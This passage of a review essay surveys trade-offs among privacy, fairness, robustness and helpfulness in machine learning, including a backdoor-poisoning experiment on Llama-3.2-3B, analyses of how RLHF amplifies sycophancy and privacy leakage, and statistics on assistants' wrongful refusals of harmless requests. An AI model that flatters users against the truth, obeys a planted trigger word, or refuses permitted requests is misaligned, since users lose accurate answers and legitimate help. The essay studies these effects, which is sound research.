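Their guideline lists factors that influence overfitting and memorization, and notes whether each defence and each attack goes with more or less of each factor. If a defence and an attack point in the same direction on a shared factor, the guideline predicts that the defence increases the risk. If they point in opposite directions, it predicts a decrease. For adversarial training and membership inference, the entries are:

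| Shared factor | Adversarial training | Membership inference | Predicted leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of training records | More | Fewer | Lower |
| Rare kinds of record | Fewer | More | Lower |
| Reliance on stable features | More | Less | Lower |
| Distance from records to the decision boundary | More | Less | Lower |
| Difference in outputs between members and non-members | More | More | Higher |
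| Model capacity | More | More | Higher |

Four of the six factors predict less leakage, but experiments have found more leakage. Under the guideline, an expert resolves such disagreements by picking the factor that the attack mainly exploits. Here that factor is the difference in outputs, which correctly predicts more leakage, but it is much easier to pick for someone who already knows the experimental result.

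Duddu and colleagues report that the guideline agreed with most published findings, though they had drawn its entries partly from the same papers. New predictions are a better test, and 14 of the 56 pairs of defence and risk they considered had no published results. They tested the guideline's predictions for two of these that were easy to implement, and report that experiments confirmed both. One prediction was that fairness constraints make it harder to reconstruct training records.

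In *AMULET*, Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) built a software library for such experiments and tested three more pairs. One pair was adversarial training and attribute inference, in which an attacker guesses a trait such as a person's race or sex. The guideline lists two factors that the defence and the attack share, and both predict a lower risk. But on census data, the attack's accuracy rose by about two percentage points for each attribute. On face photographs, its accuracy for race rose from 66.8% to 72.4% at one setting of the defence, but only to 67.8% at the strongest setting. Waheed and colleagues call the result inconclusive, partly because the defence barely worked on the photographs.

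In the other tests, adversarially trained models seemed easier to copy, especially on harder datasets. Removing outliers from the training data had no meaningful effect on copying. Waheed and colleagues conclude that side effects vary so much with the data, model and settings that developers must measure them directly. The guideline can still help developers decide what to test first.

They also tested a language model, Llama-3.2-3B, which has three billion parameters. They trained it to label film reviews as positive or negative, using 67,349 records. An attacker had inserted a nonsense word into some records and given them all the same label, so that the model would give that label to any review containing the word. The table shows how often the attack succeeded:

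| Poisoned records | Ordinary training | DP-SGD, ε = 8 | DP-SGD, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17.4% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% |

Private training lowered accuracy on clean reviews by at most 2.0 points at ε = 8 and 7.6 points at ε = 1. It protected strongly against 67 poisoned records but hardly at all against 3,367, so a test at only one level of poisoning could have made it look either effective or nearly useless. The formal guarantee doesn't explain the protection against 67 records, because at ε = 1 it allows them to multiply an outcome's probability by up to e⁶⁷. A filter that deletes words that look out of place kept the attack's success rate near 8% at every level of poisoning and lowered accuracy by about two points, but it provides no privacy guarantee.

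### Combining several defences

A developer who needs several properties must usually apply several defences to the same model. Szyller and Asokan, in *Conflicting Interactions among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, warned that defences that work alone can conflict when used together. Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2025), in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses Without Conflicts*, propose a rule for predicting such conflicts, based on when each defence acts (before, during or after training) and whether a later defence removes something that an earlier one needs. For example, an owner can prove that a model was stolen if it has memorized odd records that the owner planted, but a later defence against poisoning might make the model forget them.

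*Deployment Concerns for ML Systems* (2026), from Aalto University's Secure Systems Group, reports that the rule was right for 27 of 30 previously untested combinations, while the abstract of *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* gives an accuracy of 86%. Both figures are encouraging. The researchers also combined three defences successfully, but the latter paper presents these tests only as illustrations.

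### All four properties

In *An Adversarial Perspective on Accuracy, Robustness, Fairness, and Privacy* (2022), Gittens, Yener and Yung review all four properties, consider attackers who exploit several trade-offs at once, and recommend causal models as a common remedy. The paper is a survey and doesn't include an experiment that varies the four properties together. Duddu and colleagues object that it doesn't systematically study why the side effects occur. Aalto University's Secure Systems Group describes how one attacker might poison the training data to make another's privacy attack more effective, and reports testing its predictions about such cooperation in five new cases.

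Cresswell's pairwise catalogue is the broadest summary of harmful interactions. It covers fairness, privacy, robustness, explainability and the measurement of uncertainty, but accuracy only indirectly. Some of the harms it lists involve no trade-off inside the model. For example, a bank usually has to collect sensitive data about group membership to check whether a classifier is fair, and someone could steal that data. Other harms come from trying to protect people. Removing the records most exposed to privacy attacks, for instance, can leave a different group exposed.

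The catalogue lists only harms, so it can't show how often they occur. Duddu and colleagues also recorded helpful effects. For example, enforcing demographic parity can make it harder for an attacker to infer a person's sensitive attribute from the model's predictions.

Very few experiments vary all four properties on one dataset. FairPATE's frontier leaves out attacks, Singh and colleagues' comparison leaves out privacy, and the Llama experiment leaves out fairness. One reason is the number of models to train. Five levels each of privacy, parity and robustness require 125 models, and training each ten times to average out chance takes 1,250 runs. Most of the existing evidence therefore comes from small image classifiers and models of tabular data. AMULET can't yet fill the gap because it doesn't support combining adversarial training with DP-SGD.

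## What preference training does to a language model's other trust properties

Experiments on classifiers usually apply a method meant to improve one property and measure its effect on one or two others. Researchers can train a language model for generally good behaviour, usually through preference training, and then test several properties that the training did not target. Some side effects of preference training resemble the conflicts found in classifiers.

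A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word. After training it on huge amounts of text, developers collect comparisons, in which a person reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate the chosen answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains a second network, the reward model, to give each answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y) such that

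$$\Pr[y \text{ beats } y'] = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))}}.$$

An answer that scores one point higher should therefore win 73% of comparisons. An algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the language model so that its answers score highly, with a penalty for moving far from the original model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. According to *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026), developers have widely adopted DPO for production-scale models.

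### Five tests before and after training

In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) trained three Pythia models, with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and a Llama model with 7 billion. They used about 100,000 comparisons from Anthropic's public dataset on general helpfulness and harmlessness. They tested each model before this training, after supervised fine-tuning, and after either PPO or DPO. The table shows changes relative to the first test, averaged over the four models and both algorithms.

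| Property | Test | Change | Stage mostly responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing wrongdoing | 983 descriptions of immoral acts; share the model calls acceptable | Fell 31% (better) | Both |
| Stereotypes | 1,152 stereotyped statements; share the model agrees with | Rose 150% (worse) | Supervised fine-tuning |
| Truthfulness | 817 multiple-choice questions; share answered correctly | Fell 25% (worse) | Supervised fine-tuning |
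| Privacy | 1,800 requests for details the model was told to keep private; leakage | Rose 12% (worse) | PPO or DPO |
| Toxicity | About 1,200 sentence openings that invite abuse; worst of five completions | Hardly changed | Small rise, then small fall |

The training data explains the toxicity result. A commercial toxicity detector rated 5.7% of the chosen answers as highly toxic, compared with 8.6% of the rejected ones. Imitating the chosen answers teaches the model some toxic language, and comparing them with the rejected answers then teaches it to avoid some of it.

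"Privacy" means something different here than in differential privacy. In a typical test, the prompt lists four people's phone numbers, tells the model not to reveal them and then asks for one. A model that leaks the number has disobeyed an instruction but revealed nothing about its training data. Li and colleagues suggest that comparisons based on helpfulness teach the model to comply with the latest request without teaching it why privacy matters.

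They also suggest that the rise in agreement with stereotypes comes from sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user says or seems to believe. This is plausible, but their tests can't separate sycophancy from a simpler habit of answering "yes". In the stereotype test, "yes" is always the biased answer. In the wrongdoing test, the model is asked whether an act is morally wrong, and every act is, so "yes" is always correct. A model that always answered "yes" would get the worst possible score for stereotypes and a perfect score for ethics. The largest deterioration and the only clear improvement could therefore have the same cause. Adding statements that contradict stereotypes to the first test and innocent acts to the second would show how much of each change comes from answering "yes" by habit.

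The relative percentages also need to be read alongside the absolute changes. The 31% improvement is a fall in missed wrongdoing from 56.8% to 38.3% with PPO and 40.3% with DPO, or about 17 percentage points. Agreement with stereotypes rose by more than 40 points, from below 40% to above 80%. The fall in truthfulness may be much smaller in absolute terms. Each question has four or five options, so guessing gives an accuracy of 20% to 25%. If a model started at 32%, losing a quarter of its accuracy would lower it by 8 points to 24%, which is close to guessing.

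All four models date from 2023 and are small by current standards, and all the comparisons came from a single dataset. Li and colleagues expect similar trends in larger models because earlier work found that larger models are not inherently more trustworthy. But that work concerned how trustworthy models are, not how much preference training changes their trustworthiness. The experiment is good evidence that general preference data can damage properties nobody trained for, but the size and even the direction of the effect could differ with other data.

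### Tracing the damage to training examples

To find out which comparisons caused the changes, Li and colleagues used influence functions. These estimate how a model's loss on a test example z′ would change if a training example z counted for slightly more:

$$I(z, z') = -\nabla L(z')^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z),$$

where H is the curvature of the average training loss. If the two gradients point the same way, giving z more weight lowers the loss on z′. Suleymanov and colleagues used the same kind of formula to explain why small groups leak more.

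Calculating H exactly is impossible for a model with billions of parameters, so the team used an approximation called DataInf. They compressed fine-tuning's change to each layer into a much smaller matrix, and replaced the usual loss with the loss for the training stage they were studying. Each test example consisted of the model's answers before and after that stage. The resulting score, between −1 and 1, estimates how far a training example pushed the model in the direction the model moved during that stage.

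Li and colleagues picked out conversations that seemed likely to do harm, and the scores mostly matched their intuition. In some cases a few examples accounted for most of the change. Developers could therefore try removing the worst examples, but they would have to retrain the model and test it again to know whether this worked. The mathematical justification for the method is also weak. Li and colleagues note that the loss functions are convex, but the losses are convex in the model's outputs, not in a neural network's parameters. For PPO, the scores also describe only the reward model, not the language model trained against it.

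### How a slight preference for agreement grows

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when preference training makes a model more sycophantic. They start from the ideal result of RLHF, in which training multiplies the original probability of each answer by an exponential of its reward:

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}.$$

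Here β measures how hard the training pushes for reward. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the original model agrees with it 30% of the time and corrects it 70% of the time. Raters comparing the two kinds of answer prefer the agreeing one in 60% of cases, so its reward is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. With β = 1, the trained model agrees 39% of the time. With β = 5, it agrees 76% of the time, which is a much stronger bias toward agreement than the raters' slight one.

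A model that is already confident of the truth changes much less. If it originally agreed only 1% of the time, the same training with β = 5 would raise this to about 7%. In general, the change in the rate of agreement is

$$\frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z},$$

where p is the original rate, m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^{βr} over agreeing and correcting answers, and Z is the average over all answers. The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero for a model that nearly always agrees or nearly always corrects.

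Comparing average rewards is enough to predict the direction of the change when β is small, but not when it is large. Suppose every correction has a reward of 1, while nine in ten agreeing answers have a reward of 0 and the tenth, an especially charming one, has a reward of 5. Corrections then have the higher average, 1 against 0.5. Training with β = 0.1 lowers agreement from 30% to 29%, but training with β = 1 raises it to 71%, because the charming answers come to make up most of the output. A developer who tested only light training would miss this increase.

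Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction to the reward that stops agreement from rising. In the example with the 60% preference, the developer subtracts about 0.41 from the reward of every agreeing answer, which keeps the rate at its original 30% but doesn't lower it. The correction also requires someone to recognize which answers endorse a false belief. Their experiments covered several models and datasets, and sometimes deliberately added bias. Reward gaps were common and changed the model's behaviour in every configuration.

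The same formula also predicts that preference training makes a model less sycophantic if raters reliably prefer corrections. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, emphasizes that the effect depends on the comparison data. The data that Li and colleagues used do seem to have a bias toward agreeing with users. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarizes an analysis of Anthropic's comparisons by Sharma and colleagues, who found that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. It also reports that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering.

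*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) is more pessimistic, arguing that no amount of preference data can remove the problem because a rater's choice between two answers can't show whether the chosen one was better or merely more agreeable. This goes too far, since raters who check the facts can choose the correction, and enough such choices would reverse the reward gap. The argument is stronger for questions that raters can't check, where the developer needs information from outside the comparisons, which a penalty on agreement supplies.

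Sycophancy also explains some of the results in *More RLHF, More Trust?* better than others. Privacy leakage rose mostly during PPO and DPO, when the model was learning from comparisons, as that explanation predicts. Agreement with stereotypes rose mostly during supervised fine-tuning, which uses no reward. The model may have learned agreeableness by imitating answers that raters had chosen, or it may have learned a conversational style in which answers tend to begin with "yes". Fine-tuning a model on the rejected answers would help to distinguish these explanations.

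### Training for privacy explicitly

If privacy suffers because the training data ignore it, adding privacy to the training should help. In *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems*, Lan (2026) used reinforcement learning to teach language models which personal details are appropriate to share in a given situation. An assistant that books a medical appointment may need to mention a patient's symptoms but not her salary. Training on about 700 synthetic examples substantially reduced inappropriate disclosure in models of several families and sizes, while the models stayed about as useful. The improvement carried over to PrivacyLens, a separate human-annotated test.

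This is strong evidence that preference training doesn't have to make models leak what users tell them. The main results cover only disclosure and usefulness, so they don't show how the training affects fairness or truthfulness.

Yang, Liu and Li (2026), in *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization*, added privacy to the kind of data that *More RLHF, More Trust?* examined. They trained two small Gemma models by DPO on 500 comparisons about helpfulness, 500 about harmlessness and up to 1,076 about privacy. In each privacy comparison, the chosen answer withheld an invented identifier and the rejected answer revealed it.

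| Model | Privacy comparisons | Helpfulness accuracy | Harmlessness accuracy | Log-likelihood of identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 270 million parameters | 0 | 57.9% | 46.1% | −8.0 |
| 270 million parameters | 1,076 | 58.8% | 42.7% | −10.6 |
| 2 billion parameters | 0 | 61.1% | 44.4% | −7.3 |
| 2 billion parameters | 1,076 | 59.8% | 48.9% | −31.9 |

Accuracy here is how often the model gives the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one. Privacy training made the identifiers much less likely and hardly affected helpfulness. Harmlessness fell steadily in the smaller model as privacy comparisons were added, but not in the larger one, where the results varied widely between runs. All the harmlessness figures are below the 50% expected from guessing, so neither model was very harmless by this measure to begin with.

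The privacy gain is also weaker than it looks. The models trained without privacy comparisons had never seen the identifiers, so they couldn't have memorized them. The other models had seen them as rejected answers, and the test reused those identifiers. The lower likelihoods therefore show that a model can learn to avoid particular strings, but not that it will protect new ones.

A membership inference attack gives a second measure. For the larger model, adding privacy comparisons lowered the attack's AUC from 0.80 to about 0.6, where 0.5 is guessing. But with the most privacy comparisons, the attack still reached about 0.81 on both the helpfulness and the harmlessness comparisons, about the same as without any. The overall figure fell because the attack failed on the privacy comparisons, which made up much of the test. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this mixture may explain part of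 the fall. Their method doesn't reliably protect the people behind the original comparisons.

### When privacy examples reduce fairness

Explicit training for one property can also damage another. In *The Tug of War Within*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned language models on 1,000 safe answers to questions about privacy. They then measured "awareness", the share of sensitive questions that an automated judge says a model handles appropriately. That might mean refusing to give out an actor's home address, for privacy, or rejecting a question that insults an ethnic group, for fairness.

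Because they had found that the privacy examples reduced fairness awareness, they also tried adding 1,000 fairness examples. The last column shows results for their own remedy, SPIN, which involves no fine-tuning. Each cell lists fairness awareness first, then privacy awareness.

| Model | Original | Privacy examples | Privacy and fairness examples | SPIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 66.8% / 74.1% | 36.5% / 82.7% | 54.2% / 79.0% | 75.0% / 84.5% |
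| Mistral-7B | 62.3% / 66.4% | 52.9% / 78.1% | 55.7% / 77.9% | 63.4% / 71.5% |
| Vicuna-7B | 55.0% / 37.6% | 45.1% / 49.0% | 40.5% / 53.0% | 57.8% / 44.1% |
| Llama2-7B | 73.9% / 75.0% | – | 54.8% / 67.6% | 77.5% / 84.3% |

Qian and colleagues attribute the conflict between fairness and privacy to parts of the network that serve both, so that training for one disturbs the other. To find these parts, they multiply each weight by the gradient of the loss with respect to it. The size of the product estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were zero. They score the weights once on fairness examples and once on privacy examples, then select those among the highest-scoring on both. Their method, SPIN, sets these weights to zero, except any that also matter for general ability. In Mistral-7B, this changes about 30 weights out of 58.7 million in each block they edited.

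SPIN improved both kinds of awareness in all four models and left scores on general tests almost unchanged. This shows that the original models were inside the Pareto frontier. The result is weaker evidence for the proposed cause, because SPIN edits the original model rather than repairing a fine-tuned one. A more direct test would be to freeze the shared weights during privacy training and check whether fairness survives.

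General damage from fine-tuning could explain much of this pattern. Fairness awareness ended below its original level in every model, even when half the examples were about fairness, and Llama2 lost awareness of both privacy and fairness. Training on privacy examples also reduced appropriate handling of toxic requests, from 67.2% to 45.0% in Qwen2, so the loss isn't specific to fairness. If fine-tuning on any 1,000 short conversations weakens a model's existing caution, privacy may have improved only because the examples restored caution about privacy. Fine-tuning on unrelated conversations would show how much of the loss is due to the privacy examples.

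The measure of awareness also favours models that refuse. After SPIN, the models used phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot" more often, and the judge could count a refusal as appropriate even if the model had not recognized the problem. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't reliably distinguish a model that understands an issue from one that is merely sensitive to it.

The "fairness-privacy conflicts" in the title therefore have little to do with the theorems about differential privacy and equal treatment. The experiment doesn't limit the influence of any one training record or compare error rates between groups.

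### One reward model with two aims

Anthropic's comparisons explicitly target both helpfulness and harmlessness, but training on both together can weaken one of them. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained reward models on only the helpfulness comparisons, only the harmlessness comparisons, or both. They used three sizes each of GPT-2 and SmolLM2 and repeated every run with three random seeds, which made 54 reward models in total. Each test measures whether the reward model gives the best answer the highest score. The averages below weight every task equally.

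| Test | Helpful only | Harmless only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 helpfulness tasks, average | 51.3% | 43.9% | 50.3% |
| 8 harmlessness tasks, average | 30.5% | 70.8% | 60.6% |
| Dangerous requests, should refuse | 0.2% | 95.8% | 41.6% |
| XSTest, should refuse | 11.5% | 98.7% | 86.1% |
| XSTest, should answer | 91.4% | 5.8% | 63.9% |

Combining the aims lowered scores by about 1 point on the helpfulness tasks and 10 points on the harmlessness tasks. The loss on dangerous requests was much larger and would matter a great deal if a developer trained a chatbot with this reward model.

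But the harmlessness-only model gets its high average largely by preferring refusal almost everywhere. XSTest contains alarming-sounding requests, some of which should be answered and some refused. Averaged over those two groups, the harmlessness-only model is right 52% of the time, the helpfulness-only model 51%, and the combined model 75%. Only the combined model has learned much about when to refuse. A combined model's shortfall against a single-purpose model is therefore a poor measure of conflict when most of the tasks reward the one behavior the single-purpose model has learned.

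Tanwar and Atanasova also report "retention", the combined model's accuracy on cases that at least one single-purpose model gets right. It averaged 57% on helpfulness tasks and 62% on harmlessness tasks. When one single-purpose model nearly always prefers to answer and the other nearly always prefers to refuse, one of them is right in almost every case, so retention is close to the combined model's overall accuracy.

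The internal analysis identified the neurons most active on each kind of data. The helpfulness and harmlessness models shared about half of these neurons, compared with 30% in a random baseline. Switching off the shared neurons in the combined model lowered its accuracy by 10.0 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 points on helpfulness tasks. Switching off the neurons specific to one aim lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points.

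They then copied the activity of the shared neurons from each single-purpose model into the combined one. A score of 1 means the two transplants always moved accuracy in the same direction, and −1 means they always moved it in opposite directions. On harmlessness tasks, the score was −0.50 for the shared neurons and 0.38 for randomly chosen ones. On helpfulness tasks, the scores were −0.04 and 0.09. The evidence that the two aims compete for the same neurons therefore comes mainly from eight harmlessness tasks.

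They also found that switching off the helpfulness neurons in the helpfulness-only model made it worse at helpfulness tasks and better at harmlessness tasks. They interpret this as a sign that the neurons suppress harmlessness, but there is a simpler explanation. The model started far below chance on most harmlessness tasks, so any damage that made its scores more random would have raised its accuracy toward chance.

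### Comparing the causes with those in classifiers

An ordinary classifier often treats groups unequally because its loss doesn't account for them. Preference training can fail in the same way on a property that its comparisons don't cover. This is the best explanation for the rise in leakage that Li and colleagues found, since Lan got models to disclose less by training for that directly. Training for the missing property resembles adding a fairness constraint, and the model may likewise learn the new examples without learning the general rule, just as fairness constraints made decision trees memorize individual borrowers.

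Conflicts that arise from shared representations correspond to those that Than traced to the type of model, where a richer model might satisfy both requirements. If the conflict comes from a shortage of neurons, the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness should weaken as reward models grow. Running the comparison on much larger models would test this. Clipping and added noise, which make private training unfair, can't explain these results because ordinary preference training doesn't use them.

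Helpfulness unavoidably conflicts with other trust properties only on particular prompts. If a user asks for a phone number that the model has promised to keep private, the model can't both comply and keep its promise. Similarly, if raters want users to be told they are right, no honest answer can satisfy them when the user is wrong. Whether helpfulness and harmlessness must conflict more generally is a separate question. But a model doesn't have to endorse more stereotypes or answer fewer factual questions correctly to be helpful, because it can reject a stereotype and still answer everything else well.

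## What the results predict for helpful, honest and harmless systems

Theorems about classifiers can't settle whether helpfulness must conflict with harmlessness. Differential privacy and equal opportunity are mathematical conditions, so a proof can establish exactly when they conflict. The aims of an AI assistant have no agreed mathematical definitions.

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, defined an aligned assistant as one that is helpful, honest and harmless. A helpful assistant clearly attempts the task, asks for missing details and redirects ill-informed requests. An honest one gives accurate information, is right 80% of the time when it claims 80% confidence, and doesn't misrepresent its own abilities. A harmless one doesn't offend or discriminate, refuses to help with dangerous acts and takes care when giving sensitive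 advice. Askell and colleagues consider all three criteria at least somewhat subjective, and expect views of what is harmful to vary across people and cultures.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) mostly let paid raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, and collected no separate comparisons for honesty. Their models therefore learned these raters' preferences, which no theorem covers.

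Askell and colleagues distinguish conflicts within one person's interests from conflicts between people. Honest criticism may hurt the user who asked for it, but they suggest that such conflicts are superficial if being helpful, honest and harmless all mean serving that user's interests. The conflict is real when someone wants help building a bomb to use on others, because no reply serves everyone.

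The classifier results still suggest what to look for. Each prediction below is inferred by analogy from the classifier result beside it, which doesn't prove it.

| Result for classifiers | Prediction for an assistant |
|---|---|
| A purely private algorithm whose every output must be fair, whatever the population, can output only constant classifiers (Agarwal) | An assistant that must never help an attacker, and can't tell attackers from other users, can only refuse |
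| Several fairness methods work better if they can use people's group membership, which is sensitive | Knowing more about users lets an assistant help more of them for the same harm, at a cost in privacy |
| Private and adversarial training often reduce accuracy most for small or hard-to-classify groups | Wrongful refusals fall mostly on people with unusual requests |
| Better data and training raised clean and robust accuracy together | Wrongful refusals and harmful answers can fall together |

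### When an assistant can't tell users apart

Suppose 990 homeowners and 10 burglars send an assistant the same question about the weak points of a window lock. An assistant that sees only the text must answer both groups at the same rate. If it answers 30% of the time, it helps about 297 homeowners and 3 burglars. To be certain of helping no burglars, it has to refuse everyone.

This reasoning allows only a full answer or a refusal, but a third kind of reply might help homeowners without helping burglars. Mattsson and colleagues tried to get such a reply from Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 5.5. The model refused to suggest ways to make a coworker unhappy, but listed them for a user who claimed to be the target. The researchers then asked for an answer that would help this user only if the claim was sincere. The model replied that this was impossible but that it could come close,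 and suggested keeping notes and talking to a manager.

To find out whether the conflict is fundamental, Mattsson and colleagues model the defender and the attacker as players in a game where one's gain is the other's loss. In an invented example, a homeowner watches one door each night and a burglar picks a door to try. Neighbours may spot him at the front door. The table gives the homeowner's chance of stopping him.

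| | Burglar tries the front | Burglar tries the back |
|---|---|---|
| She watches the front | 100% | 0% |
| She watches the back | 50% | 100% |

Her best plan is to watch the front on a random third of nights, which stops him two thirds of the time whichever door he tries. In a game with thousands of options, neither player may be able to work out a best plan alone. An AI adviser can, but both players see its advice. Mattsson and colleagues prove that three conditions can't all hold:

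1. In every game, the advice lets the defender work out her best plan.
2. In at least one game, the attacker still can't work out his.
3. The advice is public, and both players have everything they need to interpret it.

The proof shows how an attacker can work out his own best plan from the defender's. He first finds which of his options do best against her plan. He then mixes these options so that she does equally well with every option she uses. If the burglar tries the front with probability q, she stops him with probability q when she watches the front and 0.5q + (1 − q) when she watches the back. Setting these equal gives q = 2/3. In larger games, this step means solving a system of linear equations, which has a single solution in almost every game. That is easier than finding a best plan without knowing hers, so an attacker may be able to find his only after seeing the advice.

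"Easier" here means easier to divide among many processors. A computer can do both calculations in a reasonable time, but many processors can share the work of solving linear equations, and computer scientists conjecture that they can't share the other task as effectively. Mattsson and colleagues also prove a version with a larger difference in difficulty. In that game, a defender divides guards of different strengths between two targets, and planning requires knowing whether the guards can be split into two groups of exactly equal strength, which no known method can determine efficiently in general.

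The theorem is weaker than the prediction in two ways. First, it shows that an adviser can't help fully in every game, but the adviser can still help fully in some games and stay silent in others. Second, it defines harm by information rather than damage. The homeowner who follows her plan stops two thirds of the burglar's attempts however much he knows, so the advice does her no damage even though the theorem's definition makes it fully harmful.

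In Mattsson and colleagues' second model, a treasure lies in one of two places, and each of two players searches one. A player who finds it alone gets 1 and the other gets 0. Otherwise each gets 1/2. Without advice, each averages 1/2. If the adviser tells only the defender where the treasure is, she always finds it, and half of the time she finds it alone, so she averages 3/4. If it tells both players, they always split the treasure and she averages 1/2 again, so public advice can't help her.

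Another of their games avoids the conflict. Half of the time, the hidden fact is useful only to the defender, and otherwise it is useful only to the attacker. Whoever can use the fact wins outright by learning it. If the adviser reveals everything, the defender averages 1/2, the same as with no advice. If the adviser reveals only the facts that are useful to the defender, and otherwise gives the same vague message, the defender's average rises to 3/4. Private advice couldn't do better, and the attacker gains nothing from what he hears. A public adviser can therefore be fully helpful and harmless when different facts help each side.

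These results depend on several assumptions:

- The players meet once, and the attacker wants only to hurt the defender.
- The adviser can solve any game or knows all the hidden facts.
- The attacker can calculate anything the defender can.
- He can make any request she can, and she has no secret key for decoding the advice.
- In the games with hidden facts, the players start with the same beliefs and trust the adviser, which can't commit itself in advance to silence.

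A chatbot's replies are usually private, so "public" advice represents advice from an assistant that has no information about who is asking. The results apply less well if the assistant can get that information.

### Knowing who is asking

Suppose the assistant asks each of the 1,000 people a follow-up question before it explains the lock, and that 90% of homeowners and 30% of burglars answer convincingly. It then helps 891 homeowners and 3 burglars. Without the question, it could help only 297 homeowners while helping the same number of burglars, so the extra information moves the Pareto frontier.

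Mattsson and colleagues suggest such questions, along with vetting users and monitoring their activity on other platforms. They also warn that an attacker may invent experiences or behave well for several rounds if the advice is valuable enough. The question would be useless if 90% of burglars learned to answer it convincingly.

Anthropic already vets some users. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model with two levels of safeguards. Everyone can use Fable, which blocks certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Only vetted people and organizations can use Mythos directly, with fewer restrictions in those fields. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company kept this arrangement for the next version in November. The model is the same, so vetted users get more help because Anthropic knows more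 about them. This is good evidence that context changes what a developer will allow, but it doesn't measure how much harm the vetting prevents.

Context within a request may also help. *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi's review of Anthropic's tests, reports that the model refused 0.04% of harmless requests that came with rich context and 0.71% of Anthropic's standard harmless requests. The two tests used different requests, so the difference may not come from the context.

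An assistant that judges intentions needs a user's history, identity or private circumstances, and the resulting loss of privacy is hard to measure. Mattsson and colleagues ask which of this information the assistant should be permitted to use. A sincere user who values privacy may look like an attacker with something to hide. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) lists data retention among the subjects of customer feedback.

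Extra information can also hurt the person it is meant to help. In another of Mattsson and colleagues' games, a defender is equally likely to be strong or weak. If the attacker doesn't know which she is, the attacker makes a minor attack and her payoff is 2. An adviser that can prove her strength will do so when she is strong, because the attacker then leaves her alone and her payoff is 3. But the attacker now takes the adviser's silence as a sign that she is weak and launches a major attack, which gives her −10. Her average payoff falls from 2 to −3.5. The players' interests in this game aren't strictly opposed, and an adviser that could commit to revealing nothing would avoid the problem.

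### Who gets the wrongful refusals

Average refusal rates can hide large differences between users. If an assistant wrongly refuses 0.23% of harmless requests, and all those refusals fall on a topic that makes up 2% of harmless requests, people who ask about that topic are wrongly refused 11.5% of the time.

The available evidence suggests that wrongful refusals are concentrated in certain topics. The 0.23% is the actual rate for Claude Opus 4.5, according to *claude opus 4 5 model card alignment and safety*, a review on the forum LessWrong. Those refusals occurred mainly on requests about chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking, so they would affect a security engineer or a charity worker far more often than someone who wants recipes.

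Separate safeguards around a model can add to these refusals. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* reports that Fable 5's safeguards sometimes caught harmless requests and triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Researchers were among those who complained. The outlet is obscure, but Anthropic's later card supports the general point, reporting that Fable 5.1's safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch but still block some benign uses.

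There is less evidence on language. *Section 8*, a page of notes on Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports minimal differences between seven languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Korean. But that result covers how the model handled harmful requests, not how often it refused harmless ones, and all seven languages have many speakers. A proper test would make the same harmless requests in less common languages and dialects and compare refusal rates.

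The prediction is therefore right that the harm is concentrated but may be wrong about why. Private training harms small groups partly because it hides the influence of rare records. A virologist's request, by contrast, seems to be at risk of refusal because it resembles an attacker's, as photographs of cats resemble photographs of dogs. More examples of virologists' requests would help only if something in the text distinguishes them from attackers' requests.

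### Whether both kinds of error can fall

The conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness looked severe in early assistants. Bai and colleagues found that a reward model trained mainly for one did much worse than chance on the other. Earlier in the project, many of their assistants recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure.

Much of this came from how they collected the data. For harmlessness, raters tried to provoke the model and then picked the more harmful of two replies. The model learned from these comparisons what to avoid but not what a good reply to a harmful request looks like, and a flat refusal was enough to score well. Using a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem.

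Training on both kinds of comparison also let reward models learn both aims. Larger models, up to 52 billion parameters, did better on both and were less sensitive to how the two kinds were mixed. This suggests that the drop in performance Tanwar and Atanasova measured when they combined the aims in small reward models would shrink in larger ones.

Anthropic's tests of finished models allow a rough comparison over time. The figures for Opus 4 and 4.1 on harmful requests come from Anthropic's *Claude 4 1 System Card*, and the rest come from the LessWrong review and *Section 8*.

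| Model | Harmful requests it failed to handle harmlessly | Harmless requests it refused |
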